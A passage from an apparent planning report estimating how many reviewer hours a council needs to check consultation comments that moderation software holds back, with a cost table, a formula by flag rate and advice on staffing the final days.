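| Checking a sample of comments that passed | 200 × 2 reviewers × 1 minute | 400 |
| Total | | 1,600 (about 27 hours) |

If the other proportions stay the same, the total in hours for a flag rate *f* is

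$$H=500f+6.7$$

The work takes about 12 hours at a flag rate of 1%, which is closer to what PublicInput found, and about 57 hours at 10%. The council therefore has time for a fairly cautious threshold, but not for one that holds a large share of the comments.

At the reading speed that PublicInput assumed, one person could read all 5,000 comments in about 20 hours. A council whose analysts read every comment anyway would save little time by letting software exclude some. The software's main benefit is that the council can put 4,800 comments online immediately.

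The average of about seven held comments per working day also understates the load near the deadline, when many people respond. If a third of the comments arrive in the last two days, reviewers will have about 67 held comments to read, which will take them about four and a half hours combined. The council should book reviewers for those days and keep voting open for a week after comments close, so that a comment held on the final evening can still receive votes.
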